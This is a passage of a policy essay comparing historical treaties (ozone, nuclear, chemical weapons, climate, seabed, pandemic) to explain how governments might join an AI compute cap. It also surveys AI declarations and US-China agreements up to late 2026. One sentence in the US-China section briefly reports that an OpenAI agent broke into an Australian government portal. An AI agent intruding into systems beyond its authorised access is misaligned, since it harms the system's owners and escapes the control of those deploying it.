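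Fear of skin cancer and the low cost of limits were enough to bring the United States into the protocol. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring Americans about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. The agency expected a benefit of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. DuPont, the main American producer, had already announced that it could sell substitutes within five years if it had the right incentives.

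The Montreal Protocol is one of the clearest cases of governments joining a treaty for payment. China and India used few CFCs but expected hundreds of millions of people to buy fridges, and they stayed out in 1987. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. They gave it $160 million for the first three years and agreed to add up to $80 million if more countries joined, mainly with China and India in mind. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

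Countries also stood to lose more trade by staying out. UNEP's *Article 4*, which sets out the trade rules, required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members from January 1990. UNEP's original version also provided for a later ban on products that contained them. From 1993, any of the chemicals a member exported to a non-member counted towards the exporter's own limit, which gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. South Korea, which exported fridges and cars, joined in 1992, soon after members agreed on a list of products to ban.

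Taiwan is better evidence that exclusion worked. Its disputed statehood kept it out of the protocol, so it received nothing from the fund, yet it cut its CFC use. Brack explains that members could exempt a non-member from the trade restrictions if it showed that it was keeping to the limits, which gave Taiwan a reason to do so. A compute cap could use the same rule for Taiwan's chipmakers. It is harder to say how many other countries joined because of the ban. Brack reports that the negotiators later disagreed about the relative importance of the ban's aims.

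The payments were small. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* lists $4.5 billion in grants to 144 developing countries, an average of about $31 million each over more than three decades. That was enough only because complying was cheap. Many American industries replaced CFCs faster or at lower cost than forecasters expected, and developing countries could wait and copy them. Members still have to renegotiate the fund's budget every three years, and IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, included the 2027–29 budget among the topics for the November 2026 meeting.

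### Nuclear weapons: protection and the supply of fuel

In the usual account of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (Herzog 2025) finds five kinds of explanation in the research: national security, international pressure, norms, benefits that depend on the treaty, and domestic politics. Several of these could have mattered at once.

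*Leaders and Laggards*, a 2004 working paper by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar, was an early attempt to separate them. Way and Sasikumar asked why some countries joined sooner than others, and considered how threats combined with defence pacts, and industrial development with energy needs. A later study of weapons treaties, *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, lists the paper among four works in which an alliance with the United States or the Soviet Union encouraged countries to ratify.

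One of those four is *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008). It follows up to 157 countries, of which 151 ratified by 2002. Verdier uses a Cox model, which estimates how the characteristics of countries still outside the treaty at each point in time affect the rate at which they join. In the main results below, the figures for income, population and aid compare an average country with one that is one standard deviation (a typical distance) above average.

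| Characteristic | Effect on the rate of joining |
|---|---|
| Long-running rivalry with another state | 41% lower |
| Defence guarantee from a superpower | 71% higher |
| Membership of the Rio Pact, the US alliance with Latin America | 57% lower |
| Higher income per person | 35% lower |
| Larger population | 23% lower |
| More American aid per person | 4% higher |

Threatened states did join later. A superpower's guarantee almost exactly offset the effect of a rivalry (0.59 × 1.71 = 1.01). Larger and richer countries, which could most easily have built a bomb, were also slower to join. Aid made very little difference. The number of countries that had already joined also made very little difference, which is evidence against the idea that governments simply join because others have.

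These are correlations, and a guarantee can work in two ways: it makes a country safer without nuclear weapons, and it gives the protector something it can threaten to withdraw. Guarantees did not work everywhere. The Rio Pact countries were slow to join, and Verdier has no firm explanation for this, though many of them had already signed a regional treaty against nuclear weapons in 1967.

Verdier also explains why the superpowers made separate deals instead of offering everyone more. Suppose three countries would join in return for benefits worth 1, 4 and 20. A treaty that offered them all the same terms would have to give each country 20, or 60 in total. The superpowers could give much less by putting 1 in the treaty, privately offering the second country another 3, and leaving the third outside under sanctions. On this reading, Mexico and Senegal joined for the treaty's own terms, while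 NATO members and South Korea needed protection as well. India demanded nuclear disarmament, which the superpowers would not accept.

Nuclear suppliers could also pressure reluctant countries into joining. O'Mahoney's *The smiling Buddha effect* (2020) uses diplomatic records to show how policy changed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. President Nixon had ruled out "arm twisting" over the treaty in 1969, and Henry Kissinger had secretly told Japan that Washington did not want it to ratify, so that China would remain uncertain about Japan's intentions. After the test, American officials led Japan and Italy to believe that their nuclear supplies depended on ratification. Canada explicitly made ratification a condition of selling uranium to Italy and reactors to South Korea. South Korea and Italy ratified in 1975, and Japan followed in 1976.

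Many scholars had credited the United States with South Korea's decision, but O'Mahoney attributes it to Canada, which had no nuclear weapons and could not have protected anyone. That is encouraging for the Netherlands or Japan, which supply machines that AI chipmakers need. O'Mahoney also suggests that Canada could be blunter than the United States, which had many other dealings with its allies that a threat could have damaged.

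Exclusion depends on suppliers acting together. Between 1977 and 1991 they disagreed about what to sell, and Verdier finds that countries joined at about half the rate of other periods. The easiest recruits had already joined by then, which could explain some of the slowdown. Argentina, Brazil and Chile joined after suppliers tightened their rules again in 1992, but they had also become democracies, and the Cold War had ended.

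Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up little by joining because they had no plans to build a bomb. Countries that could have built one probably joined mainly because of protection and the threat of losing nuclear supplies. Civilian nuclear technology was a weaker incentive. O'Mahoney cites research by Matthew Fuhrmann in which members were, on average, no more likely than non-members to receive it.

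### Chemical weapons: an easy promise for most

The Chemical Weapons Convention required more of its members than the nuclear treaty, because it made no exception for the great powers. Countries with stockpiles had to destroy them, and the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in 2023. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe how inspectors from the treaty's organisation carry out routine checks and investigate alleged violations.

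Wasil and colleagues conclude from this and other cases that agreements attract members by sharing benefits, such as the organisation's support for peaceful chemistry. But the existence of those programmes doesn't show that anyone joined because of them. The trade penalty had a clearer influence. Members had to stop trading one group of chemicals with outsiders as soon as the treaty took effect, and a second group three years later. American chemical companies warned that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in sales. The United States and China both ratified on 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty took effect, and Russia, Iran and Pakistan joined within about seven months.

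The promise also required states to give up fairly little. By the 1990s the United States had already decided to destroy its own stockpile, and it had nuclear and conventional weapons to replace it. Egypt, which links the issue to Israel's nuclear weapons, has never joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Syria joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a gas attack near Damascus. So most states joined because they had little to give up, and the threat of exclusion probably made chemical exporters join sooner, but the trade penalty was too weak to bring in states that saw the weapons as a defence against a rival.

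### Climate: strict limits for some, then free choice for all

Kyoto could take effect only if the industrial countries that ratified it had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had produced about 36 per cent and Russia about 17 per cent. After President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, the industrial countries other than the United States and Russia accounted for only about 47 per cent, so Russia could decide whether it took effect.

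Payment brought Russia, the decisive member, into the Kyoto Protocol. Russia did not ratify until late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol's terms also favored Russia, which only had to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level. They had fallen by about a third since the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia did not have to make any real cut and would have spare permits to sell.

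The Kyoto Protocol set no limits for developing countries and let them earn money from clean-energy projects, so joining was easy for them. But countries lost almost nothing by staying out or leaving. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target and its environment minister put the cost of staying at 14 billion Canadian dollars.

Paris secured broad participation by letting each government choose its own target. It entered into force in less than a year, compared with more than seven for Kyoto. Developing countries wanted the promised climate finance, but the best explanation for such fast and broad membership is that joining required little of governments. Even so, the United States left, as Grabisch and colleagues note. It withdrew in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and withdrew again in January 2026. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*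 (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, and finds that about half of the countries that withdrew later rejoined.

### Seabed mining: rewriting a treaty for the leader

The Law of the Sea Convention is the closest precedent for developing countries' demands over AI. It declared the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind". A company that wanted to mine there had to survey two sites and give one to an international authority, whose own enterprise would mine it for everyone's benefit. The company might also have to sell its technology to that enterprise. Other rules limited production and allowed a large majority of members to change the system without the consent of the rest.

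Few countries had the technology to mine the seabed, and most of those that did objected to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. President Ronald Reagan refused to sign it in 1982, as did Britain and West Germany. The convention still collected the 60 ratifications it needed by 1993, but almost all came from developing countries; Iceland was a rare exception. These members had won fair terms on paper but lacked the companies and money to use them.

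In 1994 developing countries gave up most of those terms. A new agreement removed the compulsory transfer of technology and the production limits, let groups of countries with large mining or consumer interests block decisions, and reserved a council seat for the largest economy. Germany joined that year, France and Japan in 1996, and Britain in 1997. Developing countries lost less than it seems, because by then seabed mining looked decades away from making a profit.

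The United States signed the new agreement, but its Senate has never approved the convention. The country still uses the convention's shipping rights, on the grounds that they are customary law and belong to everyone. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under an American law, including for seabed outside any country's waters. Lower costs brought in the other rich countries, but the United States already had the shipping rights, which it valued most, and the lack of recognised title was too weak a penalty to make it join.

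An AI agreement could easily follow the same course. Developing countries might win rights to technology in the text, see the leading states refuse to join, and then have to choose between weaker terms and a treaty without those states. Because AI is already profitable, developing countries would also lose more by giving way than they did in 1994.

### Vaccines: a payment that members have to define first

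Poor countries often find a new virus first, while rich ones have the companies that can turn a sample into a vaccine. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. This led to a 2011 arrangement in which companies that receive flu samples give something in return, such as a share of their vaccines.

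The Pandemic Agreement would extend that exchange to other diseases. In May 2025, 124 countries voted for it in committee, none voted against and 11 abstained. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to the World Health Organization (WHO), and would donate at least half of that share. The United States had already left the negotiations and announced that it would leave the WHO.

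The vote did not settle the hardest part, which was the terms on which companies would get samples and genetic data. Many developing countries wanted companies to accept binding contracts first. Countries with large drug industries wanted fast access and more freedom for their companies. Negotiators moved the details to an annex, with a target of May 2026. The agreement cannot open for signature until members adopt the annex.

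Developing countries would join mainly for the payment, and the delay arises because they want to know exactly what they will get. They have some leverage because they can withhold the samples. Countries that supply training data for AI can make the same threat, but it is weaker because developers already hold copies of much of that data.

### Did the treaties that succeeded ask for very little?

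A treaty can have many members and excellent compliance yet change almost nothing. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued this in their 1996 article *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Shallow treaties need little enforcement because states don't have much reason to break them.

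If ten countries have no plans to train an AI system with more than 10^25 FLOP, they might all sign a treaty with that ceiling without being paid or threatened. If the treaty also offered them cheap chips, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the chips had persuaded them to sign.

Even the Montreal Protocol may partly fit this description. In 1997 James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that countries' cuts in CFCs in the late 1980s looked like what each would have done voluntarily, and suggested that the protocol was more symbolic than cooperative. That is plausible for the United States, which expected to benefit from acting alone, but much less so for China and India, which had planned to use more of the chemicals they agreed to give up.

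The same doubt applies to the nuclear treaty. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, sets out the sceptics' view that the treaty mostly attracts states that never wanted the bomb, rather than constraining its members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* questions whether statistics can ever settle this, because nobody can observe a government's secret intentions when it joins. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to adjust for those intentions in 2016 and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But when Jana von Stein made a similar adjustment in 2005 for an International Monetary Fund rule on currency payments, most of the rule's apparent effect disappeared.

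Historical records can provide evidence that the statistics cannot. O'Mahoney finds that after India's test, some politicians in Italy and Japan argued for keeping the option of a bomb and delaying ratification. Those governments gave up an option that some of their own politicians wanted, so their signatures are better evidence that exclusion works than even a large number from countries without a reactor. The same would be true of an AI treaty, where a signature from a country already conducting a large training run would be worth more attention than most of the others combined.

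### How AI differs from these cases

Most of these treaties regulated things with little military value. An army does not need CFCs as it may need frontier AI, and by 1993 the great powers could use other weapons in place of chemical ones. The nuclear treaty is a closer parallel to AI, but it let five countries keep their arsenals. It therefore resembles an agreement in which the leading states continue and the others hold back, and is little evidence of whether the leaders would accept a cap themselves. Verdier's results for rivals are also a bad sign for a cap that depends on the United States and China. A security guarantee could offset rivalry for South Korea or Japan, but no country is strong enough to offer one to the United States or China.

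Because private companies own frontier AI, some earlier treaties are closer comparisons than others. Governments controlled nuclear weapons, so they could promise to give them up without first persuading a company. Private companies made CFCs, but DuPont could make money from substitutes. A frontier AI company has no obvious substitute to sell if governments cap its main product, although certification might favour companies that already meet the standard. The vaccine dispute is a closer match because it also involves governments promising things that companies own. The American government has shown that it can order a company to withhold a model from foreigners, but it may find it harder to make a company supply foreigners for years at a low price.

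Inspectors may also meet more resistance from AI companies than from chemical companies, which mostly have less valuable secrets to protect. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a way of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information.

AI also changes faster than anything these treaties covered. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given level of capability would fall more than 2,000-fold in the seven years Kyoto took to enter into force. A cap with a decade-long grace period like Montreal's would be useless, because a country could reach the forbidden capability long before its limit applied. Governments could wait 12 years to rewrite the Law of the Sea's mining rules because hardly anyone was ready to mine.

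The ozone treaty had one solution to this problem. The OECD explains that members can tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a decision that binds every member six months later, without new ratifications. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could use the first procedure to lower a compute ceiling and the second to add a new kind of restriction, such as limits on research. But signing would commit a government to future ceilings it had not yet seen. China and India could accept that commitment for refrigerants because someone else was paying for the replacements.

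## What governments have signed and refused on AI

By December 2026, no government had signed an international limit on training frontier AI. Governments had signed many other texts on AI and refused some, and these choices are better evidence of what they want than their speeches.

| Text | Date | What it requires | What it offers | Who signed | Who refused or stayed out, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
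| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | Nothing binding; broad principles for military AI | More talks | About 60 countries, including the United States and China | Israel attended but did not sign |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | September 2024 | Nothing binding; more detail on human control | More talks | About 60 countries, including the United States | China, which gave no detailed reason |
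| Council of Europe convention | Opened September 2024 | Binding once in force: keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A common legal baseline | 20 states and the EU; only the EU has ratified | Ten states that helped draft it have not signed; no common reason |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Nothing binding; inclusive and sustainable AI | Voluntary joint projects | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States, which objected to excessive regulation; Britain, which found the text too vague |
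| Pax Silica | December 2025 | Cooperation on supply chains | American AI technology, secure supplies | 7 at first, 24 by June 2026 | China, the rival it is meant to counter |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña | February 2026 | Nothing binding; 20 principles on responsibility, testing and oversight | Shared information | 35 of the 85 countries present | The United States and China, without a detailed reason |
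| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | Nothing binding; wider access to AI | Voluntary sharing of tools and skills | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | No leading AI power |
| AI opportunity declaration | June 2026 | Nothing binding; treat AI as an opportunity first | A shared position with Washington | 35 countries | None publicly |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | Support for general aims | Training, cooperation centres | 29 founders | The United States, which opposes global governance of AI |
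| US-China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Talks, and a line for reporting incidents | Early warning | Both governments | None |
| US-China understanding on military AI | November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | The other side's restraint | Both leaders, by the American account | None |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons | November 2026 | Experts to draft rules within two years | A chance to shape the rules | Adopted by agreement in Geneva | None; the United States and Russia resisted binding rules |
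| Manchester Compact | Proposed November 2026 | Human oversight, disclosure, independent checks | Not yet defined | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |

### Declarations that bind nobody

The Paris and New Delhi declarations are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same American administration refused the first and endorsed the second a year later. Neither is binding, so legal obligations cannot explain the different decisions, but the content might. The Paris text called for AI to be inclusive and sustainable and for more international coordination on governing it. Vice-President Vance attacked excessive regulation at that summit. The New Delhi text was mostly about spreading AI more widely and left out the UN, so it contained little that a government opposed to international control of AI would object to.

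Washington refused to sign the Paris statement because it seemed to lead towards too much control. Britain gave almost the opposite reason, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Some observers suspected that Britain was really following Washington, which the British government denied.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), started by the Netherlands and South Korea, fit the idea that fewer governments sign more demanding texts. At The Hague, about 60 countries endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul, about 60 of the more than 90 countries present supported a more detailed blueprint. In A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, which included clear chains of command, risk assessments and sharing information about national oversight where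 security allowed.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while an adversary carries on. This is the sceptics' argument, and it apparently applies even to unenforceable promises. But Reuters also reported from the summit that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate, and the American government had changed since Seoul. With three summits and at least three explanations for the decline, we can't tell how much of it was due to the text.

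### One binding treaty and one ratification

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by members of the Council. By late October 2026 it was not in force because only the EU had ratified it, at a meeting in Moldova on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member of the Council, so three members still have to ratify, however many other countries do.

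The convention requires little of governments. It exempts national defence and lets each government choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies directly. Ukraine has said it will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU has said it will rely on its existing AI Act, which already largely carried out the convention when the EU ratified it.

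Few others have followed, more likely because a government gains almost nothing by hurrying than because ratification takes time. Three of the 21 signatories joined only in 2026, but ten signed on the first day, more than two years ago. The convention offers no chips, money or market access, and countries that stay out lose none of these. The slow uptake fits the view that agreements have to offer their members material benefits.

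Some countries helped write the convention but have not signed it. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* reports that all 46 Council members, the EU and 11 non-member states took part in drafting. Fifteen of the 19 Council members outside the EU have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. Of the 11 non-member states, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not.

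Of those ten non-signatories, Argentina, Australia and Costa Rica soon joined Pax Silica, and Serbia became a founder of the World AI Cooperation Organization. None has explained why it joined one of these groups but did not sign the treaty. They may have been attracted by chips or training, which the treaty did not offer. Joining the groups also required no new domestic law, which could explain the choice equally well.

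### Autonomous weapons after 13 years

Most governments want rules on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But the Assembly's resolutions are not binding, and the UN forum in Geneva that writes treaties on conventional weapons works by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty.

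On 21 November 2026 that forum agreed to start developing rules, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's report *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) explains how the forum reached that decision. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules. The United States seems to have accepted a faster schedule, which was a small concession while the text's legal force remained undecided.

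No government refused, but that is weak evidence of agreement, because the decision postponed the question they disagreed on. It does show that the great powers would rather join negotiations than let others write the rules without them. A compute cap might also bring governments into negotiations long before they were willing to sign it.

### Who joined the Chinese and American groups

China and the United States have each formed an international AI group, and the membership lists are the best evidence so far of what attracts countries to join.

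Twenty-nine countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026 by signing an agreement in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and reports 10 African and 12 Asian founders. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, but no country formally announced it would join until the signing.

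Pax Silica began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reports 24 members by late June 2026 and names 21, counting the EU as one. The newcomers include the Netherlands, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. Taiwan, despite its importance to chip supply, is not among the 21 named.

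| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Form | International organisation with a founding agreement | Declaration, with projects that members can join |
| What its leader promised | Training and seminars, regional cooperation centres, an AI weather-warning system | Access to American AI technology, reliable supplies, faster shipping |
| What members had visibly received | A founder's seat | A seat, a consortium of investors and, for some, bilateral projects |
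| What a country loses by staying out | Little, because anyone can download Chinese open models | Possibly some priority for chips, though outsiders can buy many of them |
| What a member has to give up | Nothing specified | Nothing specified, though Washington wants less reliance on China |

### What members have received so far

Most of WAICO's benefits are still only planned. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak institute CEIAS, Veronika Blablová notes that little is known about the organisation's funding or specific projects. She thinks it mainly brings together activities that China already runs with individual countries. If so, Laos might get much the same training whether or not it was a member.

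The same is true of the models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download many of their models, which Beijing presents as a public good. This wins China goodwill and users, but it gives no country a reason to join, because Vietnam can run a Chinese model as freely as Pakistan can. Twenty-nine countries signed anyway, and the simplest explanation is that signing required almost nothing of them.

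They may also have wanted a say in WAICO more than its services. It is new enough for its founders to influence its rules, which attracts governments that complain about receiving norms written elsewhere. Michael Caster of the human-rights group ARTICLE 19, another of the CEIAS contributors, expects WAICO to influence its members instead, because an organisation that trains officials and sets technical standards can gradually make China's preference for state control look like normal practice.

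The Pax Silica declaration speaks of giving trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology, from chips to models. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) explains why that appealed to India. In January 2025 the Biden administration put India in a second tier of countries that needed licences for advanced chips. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, before Pax Silica existed, so India's membership did not bring about the change, but it might protect India from a similar rule in future.

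India wasn't among the original signatories, and critics there called this a missed opportunity. Washington announced in January 2026 that it would invite India, and India signed in February, on the last day of the New Delhi summit. Bhandari noted that the details of access remained undefined and advised the United States to assure partners that it would not withdraw technology arbitrarily. Three months later it did withdraw technology, suspending foreign access to Anthropic's newest models for members and non-members alike.

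The suspension was still in force on 25 June, when 35 countries signed the AI opportunity declaration at Washington's Pax Silica event. The signatories included governments that had just lost access to American models. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, summarised the declaration as a commitment not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

Members of Pax Silica have received some benefits. The United States set up an investor consortium in March 2026, and it is working with the United Arab Emirates on an "AI Acceleration Partnership". But the Emirates already had close technology ties with Washington, so they might have had the partnership without joining Pax Silica. As of June, Pax Pass, a scheme to move members' AI goods through Panama with less delay, had not yet started. Nobody has published a figure for how many extra chips a member obtained by joining,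 which is needed to judge whether the benefits of membership are real.

A smaller group of governments may be forming to make firmer commitments. In November, the United States and eight other governments agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Nine governments is far fewer than 24, as one would expect if protecting a supply chain requires more of governments than expressing support for it.

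### Kazakhstan in both groups

Kazakhstan is the only country named as a member of both WAICO and Pax Silica. It borders China and belongs to a Russian-led military alliance, so if it had simply followed its security partners, it would have joined only WAICO, the Chinese group. But it also has minerals that chipmakers want, and reason to avoid depending on a single large neighbour.

Kazakhstan could join both Pax Silica and WAICO because neither asked it to leave the other. Suppose Pax Silica is worth 3 to Kazakhstan and WAICO is worth 1. If neither imposes real obligations, Kazakhstan joins both and gets 4. If Washington then required members to remove Chinese equipment, and removal cost Kazakhstan 5, it would leave Pax Silica and keep the 1 from WAICO. A country with less Chinese equipment and a removal cost of only 2 would stay in Pax Silica.

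The United States has begun to move in that direction. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes new American limits on advanced chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. A Gulf or Kazakh data centre that wanted both American chips and Chinese customers would have to choose between them. Membership will be more informative once it requires such choices.

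### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a compute cap, have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other if something goes wrong. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 to hold a dialogue between their governments. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators later claimed Washington wanted to discuss AI because China was gaining the upper hand, especially after it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai (WAICO). But the leaders had agreed to talk two months before WAICO was formed, so it can't have been what first brought the Americans to the talks.

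During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China committed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Both the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) announced these commitments. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which nearly match. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for it, and sets the next exchange for "by November 2026", where the Chinese text has "in November". Neither government's account of the leaders' next meeting, in November, mentions whether the exchange took place.

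Neither version defines an incident. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, the September text would not settle whether the US had to notify China, how soon, or how much it had to reveal. The two governments could work this out in private, and a channel with loose rules is still better than none in a crisis, but agreeing to it did not require either side to stop anything.

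Only weeks earlier, both governments had suspected that restraint would favour the other. ChinaTechNews recounts that Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, while Chinese state-backed media called Dario Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to give the United States the advantage. If each government believes that a slowdown favours the other, each will refuse one even if it would leave the balance between them unchanged. Talks might at least reveal the mistake, since they cannot both be right about who would gain.

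Who negotiates may affect what is discussed. For an earlier round in Geneva, in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. This time trade negotiators are coordinating the AI talks, and they will probably concentrate on matters such as export controls, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

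That could make it easier to trade chips for restraint, since the same officials would handle both, but there is little sign of such a trade yet. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 would remain the best chip China could buy, and only under licence. He also said Chinese customers were ordering few of them because China was trying to build its own. Bessent has a reason to play down what the controls cost, but if he is right about the orders, older chips would do little to persuade China to accept restraint. The United States would have to offer its best chips, which it is least willing to sell.

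### The November statement on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It does not mention military use or report an agreement on AI. It's possible that the leaders agreed to exactly what Bessent described and that Beijing chose not to publicise it. But until both governments publish the same words, China could say it never made the promise.

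Bessent also described the promise in several ways that would permit different things. He spoke first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally of an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then picked its own targets, that would satisfy the last version, because a human launched the operation, but it might violate the first. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

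A promise like this suits both armies because neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake. Each would probably keep to it even if the other did not, so it needs no inspectors. The same isn't true of a limit on training. The statement supports the view that a shared danger can lead rivals to agree, but only where restraint wouldn't make either fall behind.

On the same trip, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of superintelligence, according to ChinaTechNews's *Trump looks forward to 'historic' trilateral meeting with Xi, Putin* (2026). Bessent insisted that competition had nothing to do with the military understanding and that American companies had to keep their lead.

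### Obligations, benefits and alignment

Broadly, the more an agreement requires, the fewer governments sign it. Nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, 35 countries signed the detailed military principles, and 20 states and the EU signed the Council of Europe convention. Only the EU has ratified the convention, and no government has signed a cap on AI.

The exceptions suggest that an agreement's legal form is separate from the burden it places on governments. WAICO's 29 founders signed an agreement that creates an international organisation, a more formal act than endorsing a declaration, but they had to change almost nothing. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, even though it had no legal force. Governments seem to consider what a text would lead to as well as what it requires now. The Trump administration could find a mild statement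 in favour of international coordination worse than a formal agreement on supply chains.

Alignment with a great power clearly matters in both groups. Pax Silica has 20 named members besides the United States, and 13 of them have a mutual-defence treaty with the United States, through NATO, a separate alliance or the Rio Pact. The other seven are the EU, India, Israel, Kazakhstan, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of WAICO's named founders is in NATO, and several, such as Russia, Belarus and Cuba, are under American sanctions.

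But alliances do not fully explain who has joined Pax Silica, because most of NATO's 32 members have not joined in their own right. The supplies a country can offer or needs may explain which allies joined first. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are important to the chip trade, unlike Albania, a NATO member that signed the Council of Europe convention.

India and Brazil are a more useful comparison. Both are large democracies in BRICS, and both make speeches about sovereignty over their own AI. India, whose main shortage is chips, joined the group that offers them, while Brazil, which has complained most about having too little say over the rules, became a founder of the organisation that offers a say. The benefits on offer could explain both choices, but so could political alignment, since Brazil had been in a bitter trade dispute with Washington in 2025 and India was negotiating a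 trade deal. Separating the two explanations would require cases in which countries were offered good terms by a power they distrusted. Kazakhstan is the only such case so far, and a single case is weak evidence.

Signature counts can also mislead because organisers want a success, so they weaken a text until enough governments will accept it, as the Geneva forum did when it left the legal force of its rules undecided. Texts that would have failed are never offered for signature. This is partly why no government has signed a compute cap. None has been formally offered, so no government has had to refuse one. The record cannot show how many governments would sign if the United States and China did so first.

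Counting signatures also gives every country equal weight. Ninety signatures may well be better than 60 for a declaration on access to AI, but for a cap, those of the United States and China would matter more than the other 88. Almost everything those two countries have both accepted so far would have been acceptable to a government determined to win the AI race.

### Britain's proposal for a Manchester Compact

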